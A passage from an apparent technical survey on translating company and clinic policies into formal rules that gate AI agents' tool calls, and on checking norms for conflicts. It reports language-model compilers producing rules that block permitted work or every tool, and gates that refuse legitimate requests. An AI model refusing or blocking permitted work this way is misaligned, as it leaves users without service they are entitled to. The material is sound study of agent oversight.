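2. **Extract.** A language model maps each clause to candidate rules. The model may only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from the vocabulary, and a program derives the rule's type from the condition. An earlier version left the model more freedom, and in one domain it produced rules that blocked exactly what the policy permits.
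3. **Resolve.** A program checks every candidate and repairs it or rejects it.
4. **Materialise.** A program writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences, plus a report of every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a language model. The model's answers vary even at the setting meant to make them repeatable, so NOMOS runs the extraction five times and takes a majority vote on each combination of type, condition and tool. The vote removes erratic readings, but not a misreading that the model makes every time.

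The third pass puts each candidate through a fixed sequence of checks, which Yu and colleagues set out as Algorithm 1. In plain words:

1. Reject the candidate if its condition is not in the vocabulary.
2. Reject it if lifting the block would take a tool that this business doesn't have.
3. Keep only the guarded tools that exist. A rule for "all tools" survives only if its condition makes sense for every tool.
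4. If the condition is a confirmation by the user, stop guarding tools that only read data.
5. Stop guarding any tool that lacks the arguments the condition reads.
6. Stop guarding any tool that would itself lift the block.
7. Reject the candidate if it no longer guards anything. Otherwise, pass it on to the vote.

These checks need only the candidate, the list of tools and the two tables, so they take milliseconds. NOMOS repeats most of them whenever it loads a rule file, which also protects against mistakes in hand-edited rules. But each check covers only one rule at a time, so it would miss two rules that block each other.

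### How many candidates were defective

Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-Bench with a model of 26 billion parameters. The compiler's report accounts for every candidate:

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Raw candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rule blocked the tool that would lift the block (repaired) | 0 | 4 |
| Rule demanded confirmation for mere lookups (repaired) | 5 | 0 |
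| Condition read an argument the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever lift the block (rejected) | 5 | 0 |
| Rule covered "all tools" without good reason (rejected) | 11 | 2 |
| **All structural defects** | **29 (36.7%)** | **7 (13.2%)** |
| Lost the majority vote | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates merged | 42 | 45 |
| **Rules enforced** | **10** | **5** |

The rows do not add up to the number of raw candidates because repaired candidates go on to the vote. Most of the drop from 79 to 10 comes from duplicates, since five runs over the same text produced many of the same rules. The defects are more worrying. The model attached real conditions to real tools in combinations that could not work, though no candidate was rejected for naming a made-up tool.

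To measure the effect of the checks, Yu and colleagues drew a new pool of candidates and compiled it with and without the checks. Without any checks, NOMOS produced 14 airline rules, of which 8 could not function, and 5 retail rules, of which 3 could not. With all the checks on, it produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could function.

Extracted rules apparently still need checking when a larger model writes them. When Yu and colleagues had a frontier model extract the airline rules, 6 of its 91 candidates referred to arguments that their tools don't have. One rule the model produced required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could run. The airline has no authentication tool, so the rule would have blocked every call. NOMOS dropped it when it loaded the file.

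### Two wrong rules

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated. But the agent needs two of those tools to authenticate customers, one for each kind of lookup, so the rule would have blocked every tool throughout every retail conversation.

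The sixth check catches this error. The table lists the two lookups as the tools that lift the block, so NOMOS removed them from the guarded list and kept the rest of the rule. The final rule guards ten tools and still enforces the policy sentence it came from.

The second error comes from a telecom policy that Yu and colleagues used while developing NOMOS. The policy includes the instruction "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests when the bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

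This rule passes every check in Algorithm 1 but does the opposite of what the policy sentence requires. Its condition is in the vocabulary, the tool exists and has the right arguments, and the rule does not block its own remedy.

NOMOS catches this error by running the compiled rules over transcripts of an agent that worked without a gate, using only conversations in which the agent completed its task. For each pair of a rule and a tool, it counts how many of the calls the rule would have refused, and it flags the pair at 90% or more. The billing rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, or 95.9%. The compiler had attached the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The fault was therefore in applying the condition to payment requests, and deleting the whole rule would also have removed a sound restriction on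 restoring lines.

Replay can only find rules that refuse too much. It misses rules that are too weak and policy clauses that were never turned into rules, because neither produces a refusal. Replay also needs examples of the calls a rule governs. No successful airline conversation included a call to the tool that issues compensation certificates, so NOMOS could not assess the rule for that tool.

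An error that affects only some uses of a tool can also stay below the 90% line. The airline policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and NOMOS compiled it into a rule that blocks every change to a basic-economy booking's flights or cabin. But another clause allows cabin changes, even in basic economy, if the flights stay the same. Yu and colleagues found four cases where the rule wrongly blocked such a change. Translating clause by clause risks this kind of error, even when a person does it. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used as a reference contain the same mistake.

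### The effect on violations and on legitimate work

Yu and colleagues measured violations with this reference set, which has 16 rules for the airline and 11 for the shop, because scoring NOMOS with its own rules would have been circular. The agent ran on the same 26-billion-parameter model that had compiled the rules. "Changes" in the table are calls that alter the company's data:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no gate | Retail, NOMOS |
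|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Successful runs | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Successful runs without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The drop in violations depends little on how strictly one reads the confirmation clause. On the looser reading, where one "yes" from the customer may cover several announced changes, the airline violation rate still falls to 2.6%, and the retail rate falls from 13.6% to 5.3%. But on that reading, the gain in successful retail runs without a violation almost disappears.

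Of the 40 remaining violations in retail, 21 involved two clauses that NOMOS had not turned into rules, one about where refunds go and one about exchanging an item for itself. The reference set also lacked both clauses until an audit found them. Other clauses may still be missing from both the rules and the reference set, and neither the gate nor the measurement would detect them.

It is harder to judge how much legitimate work the gate prevents. With the gate, the airline agent made a third as many changes but completed more tasks. Its 8.4-point gain in single attempts could be due to chance, as could the small loss in retail, but its gains for two, three and four successes in a row are statistically significant.

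Task success is a weaker measure of legitimate work than it seems, because an airline agent can often succeed without changing any data. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, NOMOS allowed only 28 changes in 250 airline runs, yet 117 runs (46.8%) succeeded, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed no data. Because the benchmark includes so many requests that the agent should turn down, it favors a gate that refuses a lot.

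In one transcript, a customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's first call failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, NOMOS blocked the second call because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent told the customer that it could not complete the booking and handed the conversation to a member of staff. Yu and colleagues defend the block because an agent's silent retry may differ from what the customer approved, though a customer who had just confirmed the booking might disagree.

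They also had another language model examine 109 refused calls from successful runs. It classified 57 of them as permitted, and 48 of those classifications depended on whether each change needs its own confirmation. Adding one sentence to the policy could settle that question.

### Limits of the evidence

The results come from a preprint by a single company, which has not released the compiler, the extraction prompt or the gate. Yu and colleagues have published the compiled rules, the reference rules and the compilation reports, so outsiders can inspect the results but can't reproduce the translation. The structural checks cover the kinds of defect that Yu and colleagues saw in these policies, and a different policy, such as a hospital's, might produce others.

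The vocabulary is the bigger limitation for the clinic, because somebody has to decide in advance which conditions matter and program each one. A clause that needs any other condition will be left out. NOMOS extracted candidates from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy.

NOMOS also produces only rules that block calls, which is enough for a gate but not for a conflict check. It cannot express the obligations in N2 and N4, and it turns permissions into bans. For example, it turned the airline's list of grounds for cancelling into a ban on cancelling without one of them. That is surely what the airline meant, but the same treatment would turn N3 into a ban on sending records that are not de-identified. This ban agrees with N1, so the translated rules would no longer contain the weak conflict between N1 and N3. A clinic that wants to check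 its norms for conflicts should first extract obligations and permissions in their original form, then derive the gate's rules from them.

### Cedar policies and Cedar's analyser

Other researchers translate policies into languages that already have tools for formal analysis. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) have a language model write Cedar policies from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the organisation's policy documents. A program first derives a schema from the tool descriptions, which fixes the actions and data types that a policy may mention. Two critics then check each draft. The first is deterministic and uses Cedar's tools to check for syntax errors, departures from the schema, vacuous policies and policies that contradict each other. The second is a language model that checks whether the policies match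 the original text. Both return the problems they find to the model that writes the drafts.

The test resembled the clinic's situation because it used MedAgentBench, which gives agents tasks with electronic medical records. Other researchers had written an 88-rule policy for it and hand-coded checks for 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues compiled the policy into Cedar, added some rules that a model had transcribed from those researchers' code, and replayed recorded runs through the result. In the ordinary tasks, where nobody tried to mislead the agent, the Cedar policies blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record.

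Mondl and colleagues present the high rate of blocking as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones do, but rules that were far too strict would also block often. The two policy rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before writing. A live agent could do both and carry on, but the experiment used recordings, which cannot change in response to a block. It did not measure how much useful work a live agent would still complete under the rules.

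Every rule in the published files has a tag naming the policy section or line of code it came from, which helps readers find errors that Cedar's analyser cannot. According to a comment in one file, an earlier rule blocked all urgent orders, although the policy allows them when the user has asked for urgency. The analyser cannot catch a mistake like this if the rule is valid Cedar, fits the schema and contradicts no other rule.

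As with AgenticRei's extractor, part of a rule's meaning lies in ordinary code. One rule blocks prescriptions until the user has confirmed a check for allergies. A separate program decides whether they have by searching their messages for words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none". Cedar's analyser receives only the result, true or false. If a user wrote "none" in reply to another question, the program might well count that as a confirmed allergy check.

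*AutoCedar* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement. Before a model writes any Cedar, the system works out from reviewed material what the policy must achieve and traces each element of that target to a source sentence. The target then stays fixed while the model corrects its drafts. In 200 cases where a correct policy already existed, the result was logically equivalent to that policy 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. About one policy in nine still differed from the correct one, and an organisation translating its handbook for the first time has no correct policy to compare with.

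### Solver constraints and double translation

Winston, Winston and Just (2026) translate policies into constraints for a solver. According to Yu and colleagues, a language model helps with the translation under a person's guidance, and the solver checks every tool call while the agent is running. The solver can establish that a call satisfies the constraints, but the person has to make sure that the constraints express the policy.

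One can also translate the same text twice and compare the results. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this to produce tests for agents, not rules to enforce. A language model reads a passage in a manual and writes a set of checks for one scenario, such as "the agent must look in the inventory before it sends someone to the warehouse". Separately, the model writes a "world model", which describes when each tool may run and what it changes. A solver called Z3 then searches for two kinds of disagreement. The first is a sequence of tool calls that passes all the checks but breaks the world model, which suggests that a check is missing or the world model is too strict. The second is a sequence that fits the world model but fails exactly one check, which may mean that this check is too strict.

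When Z3 finds such a sequence, a language model proposes a correction to one side or the other, and Z3 searches again. A person can review the cases still unresolved when the automatic attempts run out. Anand and colleagues generated 703 test cases in six domains, including airline cabin safety, and kept 285 of them. They did not review the unresolved cases, so more might have been usable.

Anand and colleagues read all the cases that passed automatically and report none in which the checks and the world model contained the same invented rule. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 wrote both versions from the same passage. If a sentence is easy to misread in a particular way, both versions may contain that misreading, and Z3 will not flag it. NOMOS and a hand-written rule set made the same mistake on the basic-economy clause, which shows that two versions can share an error.

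### What each method certifies

| Method | What a pass certifies | An error that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, structural checks | Each rule can take effect and does not block its own remedy | A rule that is the reverse of its sentence |
| NOMOS, replay | No rule refuses 90% or more of the recorded successful calls to a tool | A rule that is too weak, or wrong only in some cases |
| Cedar's analyser, as Mondl and colleagues use it | The policies are valid, fit the schema and pass the tests for contradictory and vacuous rules | A ban that ignores an exception in the policy |
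| Solver constraints, by Winston and colleagues | Each checked call satisfies the constraints | A constraint that the person guiding the translation misread |
| MANTRA | Z3 finds no disagreement of the kinds it looks for, in sequences of up to 16 calls | A misreading that both translations share |

None of these certificates shows that a formal norm means the same thing as the policy sentence it came from. A solver or an analyser compares only formal objects, such as a rule with a schema or a set of checks with a world model. Somebody would have to translate the sentence before these tools could compare anything with it, and that translation could also be wrong. A language model can compare a rule with the English directly, as the second critic in Mondl and colleagues' work does, but its verdict doesn't prove that the two mean the same thing.

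The clinic can still make a wrong translation less likely. Whoever wrote the handbook could decide a dozen cases from the original sentence, without seeing the formal norm, and a program could then apply the norm to the same cases. The cases should include unusual ones, such as an audit entry that falls due at 22:30. Any difference between the two sets of answers points to an error in the norm or a question the handbook leaves open.

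N4 and N5 conflict late in the evening because somebody translated "promptly" as 60 seconds and "keep off" as a ban on writing. If an entry made just after the backup still counts as prompt, the handbook contains no conflict, but a checker will report one anyway. Attaching the source sentences to both norms lets the people who receive the report see that the 60-second deadline needs changing.

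## Comparing norms two at a time

Once the clinic's norms are in a formal language, a program can compare every pair of them. Five norms make 10 pairs and a hundred norms make 4,950, which is little work for a computer. Most research on conflict detection uses this approach. Every detection method in the survey by Santos and colleagues can find only conflicts between two norms.

### Five questions for each pair

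A basic checker has to answer five questions about two norms:

1. **Do the modalities clash?** A prohibition clashes with an obligation or a permission.
2. **Can the addressees coincide?** There must be an agent that both norms bind.
3. **Can the acts coincide?** There must be an act that both norms regulate.
4. **Can the conditions hold together?** If one norm applies only to children and the other only to adults, they never meet.
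5. **Do the active periods overlap?** Each norm must start before the other has ended.

The checker reports a conflict if all five answers are yes, and it can stop at the first no.

The modalities of N1 and N2 clash because N1 is a prohibition and N2 is an obligation. Their addressees can coincide because "any agent" includes the research agent. But N1 is about `health_records` going `outside`, while N2 is about the `trial_dataset` going to the `partner_university`. The program treats these as four unrelated names, so its answer to the third question is no, and it reports no conflict.

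Two facts in the ontology change the result:

```
trial_dataset       is a  health record
partner_university  is    outside the clinic
```

The act that N2 requires is now one of the acts that N1 forbids. N1 has no condition that could fail, and it applies all year, so the checker reports a conflict from 1 to 30 June. If either fact is missing, the checker reports nothing.

Of the clinic's ten pairs, four drop out at the first question because neither norm forbids anything or both do. The other six are:

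| Pair | Modalities | Same act, by name alone? | Same act, with the ontology? | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1, N2 | F, O | No | Yes | Conflict in June |
| N1, N3 | F, P | No | Yes | Weak conflict, all year |
| N1, N4 | F, O | No | No | None |
| N2, N5 | O, F | No | No | None |
| N3, N5 | P, F | No | No | None |
| N4, N5 | O, F | Yes | Yes | Possible conflict, 22:00 to 23:00 |

The algorithm is short but easy to get wrong. *Verificação de conflitos normativos em sistemas multiagentes*, by Yabe, Silvestre and Silva, presents a version in pseudocode and a small graphical tool. In its example, three norms oblige, forbid and permit a student to study at the university during the same period, and the tool correctly reports two conflicts. But as printed, the test for modalities detects an obligation followed by a prohibition and misses a prohibition followed by an obligation. The clinic lists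 the prohibition N1 before the obligation N2, so this version would miss their conflict even with a perfect ontology. The test for periods also has an "or" where it needs an "and", so it treats a norm for June and a norm for August as overlapping because the August norm ends after the June norm begins.

Anyone who installs a checker should first give it a few pairs with known answers, in both orders.

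### Unification with constraints

Comparing names works only for norms about single, fixed acts. Many norms cover a range of acts, such as sending any file to any recipient, which a formal language expresses with variables. Unification finds values for the variables that make two expressions identical. For example, `send(File, partner_university)` and `send(trial_dataset, Recipient)` become identical if `File` is the trial dataset and `Recipient` is the partner university.

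A norm can also limit the values of its variables. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, attach constraints to norms, which are comparisons such as *X* ≤ 50. They illustrate this with two norms about placing a sensor, s1, at position (*X*, *Y*) on a grid:

| | *X* | *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation to deploy s1 | 10 to 50 | 5 to 45 |
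| Prohibition on deploying s1 | 5 to 60 | 15 to 40 |
| Overlap | 10 to 50 | 15 to 40 |

Their test has three parts. The program first unifies the agents, the roles and the acts of the two norms. This succeeds here because both norms concern the same sensor and leave everything else variable. It then uses a solver to check whether any values satisfy all the constraints together, as the position (20, 20) does. Finally, it checks that the norms are active at the same time. The sensor norms pass all three parts, so the program reports a conflict.

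Vasconcelos and colleagues give the overlap for *X* as 10 to 60, and Santos and colleagues repeat the figure. The upper limit must be 50, because the obligation ends there. Vasconcelos and colleagues later remove the overlap by narrowing the prohibition, which leaves bans on *X* from 5 to just under 10 and from just over 50 to 60. This confirms that the overlap ends at 50.

### Can the agent comply outside the overlap?

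An agent may not have to break a norm even when two norms overlap. The sensor obligation covers positions that the prohibition leaves free, those with *Y* below 15 or above 40. If positions are whole numbers, the obligation covers 1,681 positions and the prohibition rules out 1,066 of them, which leaves 615.

Whether these 615 positions help depends on how one reads the obligation:

- **Deploy the sensor somewhere in the area.** The agent can choose (20, 10) and comply with both norms. There is no strong conflict.
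- **Deploy the sensor at every position in the area.** The agent has to enter the forbidden part, so the conflict is strong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues assume the "every" reading for simplicity, but they note that obligations normally need the "somewhere" reading. Their definition of compliance fits the "somewhere" reading, since it requires only one suitable act before the obligation expires. An agent that put the sensor at (20, 10) would therefore comply with both norms, even though the two conflict under their test. Kollingbaum and colleagues would call such an obligation weakly consistent.

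A checker can distinguish the two cases with one more solver call, which tests whether any act satisfies the obligation and falls outside the prohibition. If such an act exists, the report should describe it as a way for the agent to comply with both norms. Otherwise, the conflict is strong.

For any transfer from 22:00 until just before 22:59, N4's 60 seconds run out before N5 ends, so the two norms are in strong conflict. At any other time of day, the agent can comply with both.

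This calculation needs a definite transfer time, which nobody has in May. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their method for use while agents are running. They leave out norms with activation conditions and rely instead on separate rules that add an obligation when something happens. In their example, a commander asks an intelligence officer for information, and a rule immediately obliges the officer to supply it within a few clock ticks. A similar rule could turn N4 into a new obligation after each transfer, which the program would compare with N5.

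### When one act involves another

The constraints compare numbers and names, so they cannot express that flying a helicopter is part of a rescue. For this, Vasconcelos and colleagues use domain axioms, which list what an act involves. In their main scenario, a commander must evacuate aid workers from position (40, 50), but bad weather has led to a ban on flying helicopters. The axiom is:

```
evacuate  →  gather intelligence  and  fly helicopter  and  lift people out
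```

The program replaces the duty to evacuate with a duty to do each of the evacuation's three parts, and the duty to fly conflicts with the ban. The team could ask another team to fly instead, but would then have to share intelligence, which another norm forbids. A permission to share information about that one area would therefore also conflict with the norm against sharing intelligence.

Norms can also pass to other agents through delegation. In one example, a lieutenant's duty to reconnoitre an area becomes a sergeant's duty to gather intelligence there, and then a soldier's duty to conduct interviews. If another norm forbade soldiers to conduct interviews, it would conflict with the lieutenant's duty, even though the two norms name different people and different acts.

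The method wrongly treats prohibitions like obligations. A duty to evacuate implies a duty to carry out every part of the evacuation. But a ban on evacuating would also ban gathering intelligence, flying and lifting people out, even though someone who only gathers intelligence has not evacuated anyone. The program would then report a conflict with any permission to gather intelligence in that area.

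### From organisation to role to agent

Viviane Torres da Silva, Jean Zahn and others give more attention to such relations. Their program, the Conflict Checker, reads an ontology that contains the norms and the facts about the domain. It rewrites the norms into a common form (normalisation) to make them easier to compare.

*Indirect Normative Conflict* (Silva, Braga and Zahn, 2015) extends the program with an algorithm called OnCheckIn. It illustrates indirect conflict with two norms: attendees must be silent during talks, and students may ask questions during classes. The norms have different addressees, acts and settings, and neither is a prohibition. They still conflict, because a student is an attendee, a class is a talk, and nobody can ask a question while silent.

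OnCheckIn first copies each general norm down to everyone it covers. This is called propagation. A norm for a whole organisation passes to its sub-organisations and its roles, and a norm for a role passes to the agents that play it. Suppose the clinic has two roles, research and booking, played by agents called Ada and Ben. N1 and N2 then spread like this:

| Norm | Derived from | Modality | Addressee | Act |
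|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | | F | everyone in the clinic | send health records outside |
| N1.1 | N1 | F | research role | send health records outside |
| N1.2 | N1 | F | booking role | send health records outside |
| N1.1.1 | N1.1 | F | Ada | send health records outside |
| N1.2.1 | N1.2 | F | Ben | send health records outside |
| N2 | | O | research role | send the trial dataset to the university |
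| N2.1 | N2 | O | Ada | send the trial dataset to the university |

N1.1.1 and N2.1 have the same addressee, so the program only needs to compare their acts. If Ada later also takes on the booking role, any conflict between the two roles appears under her name.

Silva and colleagues prove that propagating a norm does not change whom it binds, though it does make the list of norms longer. An earlier version of the tool skipped propagation and looked up the relations for each pair of norms instead, which took less memory but more time.

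Santos and Silva (2018), in *A Novel Tool for Detecting Indirect Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, reduce the number of comparisons by grouping norms that have the same addressee and setting, then comparing norms only within each group. In their example, six norms fall into groups of three, two and one, which takes 4 comparisons instead of 15. The tool also discards copies of norms that make no sense. For instance, if a norm for one agent applies throughout a hospital, propagation may copy it to a ward where that agent never operates.

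### Four relations between acts

After propagation, OnCheckIn compares the acts. Two norms about different acts can conflict if the ontology contains one of four relations between them:

| Relation | Meaning | Example | When the norms conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | One act is a way of doing another | Flying and taxiing are ways for a plane to move | The general act is F and a specific one is O or P; or the general act is O or P and every specific one is F |
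| Composition | An act consists of several parts | Governing a system means finding violations, finding fulfilments and applying sanctions | The whole is O or P and a part is F; or the whole is F and every part is O or P |
| Orthogonality | Nobody can do both acts at once | A plane cannot fly and taxi at the same time | Both acts are O, or one is O and the other P |
| Dependency | One act must come before another | Applying sanctions requires finding violations first | The earlier act is F and the later one is O or P |

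N1 and N2 are a case of refinement, in which N1 forbids the general act and N2 requires a specific one.

Dependency would matter for N3 if, for example, sharing de-identified records depended on removing the patients' names and another norm forbade the research agent to alter records. The agent would then have permission to share de-identified records that it is forbidden to produce.

The refinement rule for obligations has the same purpose as the question about a way out. Suppose the clinic's booking agent must notify patients of a change by email or letter, and another norm forbids email. The agent can still send a letter, so by the definition in Silva and colleagues there is a conflict only if letters are forbidden too. To decide this, the program has to check norms beyond the pair it is comparing.

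The published pseudocode does not quite match the definition. It rules out a conflict only if it finds a norm that obliges or permits one of the alternatives. If no norm mentions letters, it reports a conflict, which is right only in a system that forbids whatever isn't explicitly permitted. As written, the main loop also compares each norm with itself and counts any two norms about the same act as a conflict, whatever their modalities. The actual program probably differs, because this loop would find a conflict in every set of norms.

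The rule for orthogonality produces false alarms even when it is programmed correctly. If a plane must taxi and must fly between 10:00 and 12:00, the rule reports a conflict because the duties overlap in time and the plane cannot do both at once. But the plane can fulfill both duties by taxiing to the runway and then taking off. The rule is reliable only for duties that last the whole period, such as keeping silent, or for periods too short to do one act after the other.

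### Borrowing relations from a dictionary

All these methods work only if someone has recorded the relations. Santos and Silva take some of them from WordNet, a large database of English words and the links between them. It contains synonyms such as "physician" and "doctor", opposites such as "start" and "stop", and more general terms, such as "public transport" for "train". It also records that an intensive care unit is part of a hospital and that buying something entails paying for it. The designer then only has to add the relations specific to the system.

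This could help the clinic when two people use different words for the same thing. If the privacy officer writes "doctor" and the person who drafts the research contract writes "physician", the tool can treat the two roles as one. It would not help with N1 and N2, because no dictionary records that this clinic's trial dataset consists of health records.

General vocabulary can also add links that are wrong for the clinic. In ordinary English, a record can be a file, a vinyl disc or a sporting achievement. If the tool picks the wrong sense, it may connect unrelated norms.

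### OWL-POLAR

The tools for OWL-POLAR, the norm language based on OWL ontologies, use a general-purpose reasoner called Pellet instead of a list of rules for each relation. According to Santos and colleagues, the tools identify in advance situations in which two norms could clash, by having the reasoner check whether an ontology is consistent.

For N1 and N2, the method works roughly as follows:

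1. Invent the individuals that the norms need, here an agent *a* with the research role, a trial dataset *d* and a university *u*.
2. Describe a situation in which both norms are active and concern the same act. It is June, and *a* sends *d* to *u*.
3. Add this description to the ontology and ask the reasoner whether the result is consistent.

The tool reports a conflict if the result is consistent, because the situation is then possible. If the result contains a contradiction, the situation can't occur, so the two norms don't conflict.

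The reasoner uses everything in the ontology, including definitions and exclusions that a fixed list of relations would not cover. Suppose the clinic's lawyers decided that de-identified records no longer count as health records, and someone added to the ontology that no record can be both. N1 and N3 could then not concern the same file without contradicting the ontology, so the weak conflict between them would disappear from the report even though neither norm had changed.

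In the worst case, this generality makes checking very slow. Santos and colleagues report that consistency checking in OWL-DL, the version of OWL that these tools use, is NEXPTIME-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in NEXPTIME, the class of problems that a program could solve in exponential time if it always guessed right. The reasoner will always reach an answer eventually, but for some ontologies it would take too long to be practical. We can infer little from this worst case about the time needed for a small clinic with a simple hierarchy of records.

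A related program, the POLAR Agent, limits the work by selecting which conflicts to focus on. It weights each activity by how often it occurs in plans for the organisation's goals, the cost of reaching a goal from there, and how likely the activity is to succeed. Similarly, a clinic could first check the norms about its most frequent transfers.

### What the evaluations show

The evidence for these methods is mostly worked examples and proofs. Vasconcelos and colleagues formalise their rescue scenario and show that their definitions find its conflicts. Silva and colleagues prove their result about propagation but report no experiment. Santos and Silva use one case study, an electronic commerce contract. Yabe and colleagues use the three norms about the student.

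A worked example shows that a method can find a conflict its designers already know about, but not what share of the conflicts in an unfamiliar handbook it would find, or how many of its reports would be useful. To measure that, researchers would need norms written by other people, in which several readers had independently marked the conflicts. They would also need an ontology built by someone who did not know where the conflicts were, because someone who knew would naturally include the facts that reveal them.

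Proofs are more general, but they apply only to the norms and facts that the program receives. For example, a checker proven to find every conflict between two norms could still miss one if a clinic forgot to record what its trial dataset contains.

A shorter version of the survey by Santos and colleagues concludes that no single method is best. It advises users to consider which norms and relations a method can represent, whether it is guaranteed to finish, how much computation it needs, and whether anyone has implemented it. For the clinic, the basic algorithm with refinement and propagation would probably be enough to find the conflict between N1 and N2.

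### Missed conflicts

Missing domain knowledge is the usual reason why a pairwise checker overlooks a conflict. The user sees nothing, because a missed conflict and a compatible pair both produce an empty report. There are still some ways to discover the gap:

- **List the isolated names.** A program can print every act, record type and recipient that appears in a norm but has no relation to anything else in the ontology. Before anyone added the two facts, `trial_dataset` and `partner_university` would both have been on the list.
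- **Plant a conflict.** The clinic can add a temporary norm that forbids sending any patient data to any university. If the checker does not report a conflict with N2, some fact about the dataset or the university is missing.
- **Compare the reports with the logs.** If an agent breaks one norm while obeying another and no report mentioned the pair, someone should find out which relation would have revealed it.

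A planted conflict tests only the facts it depends on, so the clinic should plant several, with different types of records and recipients.

### False alarms

A checker can also warn about a situation that never arises. Suppose one norm obliges the booking agent to tell a parent about a child's appointment, and another forbids it to tell relatives about a pensioner's appointment. Parents are relatives, so the two norms clash for any patient who is both a child and a pensioner. No such patient exists, but an OWL reasoner treats anything the ontology does not exclude as possible, so it will find the situation consistent.

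Such an alarm is easy to recognise if the report includes a concrete example with an agent, an act, a time and the relevant facts. The user can then ask the people who run the clinic whether the example could happen. If it could not, recording the missing fact, that no child is a pensioner, is better than dismissing the alarm, because the fact will also apply to every other pair of norms about children and pensioners.

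Other alarms come from a real overlap that doesn't force anyone to break a norm, as with the sensor or the taxiing plane. The user can recognise these by finding an act that fulfils the obligation without breaking the prohibition.

The report on N4 and N5 is harder to judge. N2 would allow an agent to send the trial dataset late in the evening of 30 June, so the report could matter even if the clinic's logs show no transfers after 18:00 for the past year.

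## Checking norms over time and over sequences of actions

N4 and N5 are in strong conflict for any transfer from 22:00 until just before 22:59, because the 60 seconds run out before the audit store opens again. An agent that sends its files in the afternoon avoids the conflict. To report this correctly, a checker has to account for when the agents act and in what order.

### Unavoidable, avoidable and unreachable conflicts

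We call a situation a trap if the agent has broken no norm so far but will break one whatever it does next. The research agent enters a trap when it sends a file at 22:15. This conflict is avoidable, because the agent could have sent the file earlier or waited until 22:59.

The conflict between N1 and N2 is unavoidable, because no choice of date or time helps the agent to comply with both.

A conflict can also be unreachable. If the clinic's mail gateway stopped all outgoing transfers at 18:00, no agent could send anything during the backup, so the conflict between N4 and N5 could not occur. The clinic should still record why, because a change to the gateway's hours could make the conflict reachable.

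Whether an agent can avoid a conflict also depends on who controls the event that triggers it. N4 applies only when the agent sends something. Suppose the clinic had promised to answer every data request from the university within five minutes. A request at 22:15 would then force the agent into the conflict, and nobody at the clinic could prevent it. A checker that treats every event as the agent's choice would wrongly classify this conflict as avoidable.

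### Points in time and amounts of time

The simplest checks over time compare intervals. Mustafa and colleagues gave ODRL's temporal terms fixed types, and they use the typed terms to compare an offer of data with a request for it before the two parties sign an agreement. They turn each condition into an interval of either calendar time or duration. "Before 31 December 2026" covers all times up to that date, and "at most 30 days" covers all durations from zero to 30 days. Two conditions on the same term conflict if their intervals do not overlap.

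Keeping the scales apart prevents false alarms. In one of Mustafa and colleagues' test problems, a program that ignores the types reports a conflict that disappears once each term has its type.

Each term gets one of three verdicts. "Conflict" means no value satisfies both parties, and "compatible" means some value does. "Unknown" means only one party has set a condition, so the other could still add one that may or may not fit. The whole pair gets the worst verdict given to any term.

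The main example is a negotiation between two libraries. The Bavarian State Library offers a digitised manuscript, and the French National Library requests it on its own terms:

| Term | Offer | Request | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of access | before 31 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | Conflict |
| Total period of use | at most 30 days | at most 10 days | Compatible |
| Time actually spent using it | exactly 30 days | no condition | Unknown |
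| Delay before first use | at least 1 day | none | Conflict |
| Recurring dates | every 30 days from 1 January 2026 | every 45 days from 1 June 2027 | Conflict |

A further conflict does not appear in any single row. The offer requires 30 days of metered use, but the request allows only 10 days to pass from start to finish, and nobody can use a manuscript for longer than the time that has passed. The program needs this last fact as background knowledge. With *m* for metered days and *e* for elapsed days, it has three conditions:

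- *m* ≥ 30 (offer)
- *e* ≤ 10 (request)
- *m* ≤ *e*

Together they require 30 ≤ *m* ≤ *e* ≤ 10, which is impossible. Such conditions limit one quantity or the difference between two, and a program can check large sets of them quickly.

The same arithmetic applies to N4 and N5. Suppose the agent sends a file 900 seconds after 22:00. N4 requires the audit entry by second 960, but N5 rules out making it before second 3,600, so the agent cannot comply with both.

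The method finds every conflict that follows from the policies and the background knowledge, but the background knowledge may be incomplete. Mustafa and colleagues include the rules that neither metered use nor the initial delay can exceed the elapsed time, but not the rule that their sum cannot exceed it. The library's offer seems to break this missing rule by itself, and the check would not report it. If the 30-day period starts when the library grants access, and the reader has to wait a day before starting, only 29 days remain for 30 days of use.

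### Schedules that never coincide

The last row of the library table needs a different kind of argument, because both schedules go on forever. A program could list the dates for a hundred years and find none in common, but that would not rule out a shared date later.

The two starting dates are 516 days apart. Counting from 1 January 2026, the offer's dates fall on days 0, 30, 60 and so on, and the request's dates fall on days 516, 561, 606 and so on. A shared date would require whole numbers *j* and *k* with

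30*j* = 516 + 45*k*, or 516 = 30*j* − 45*k*.

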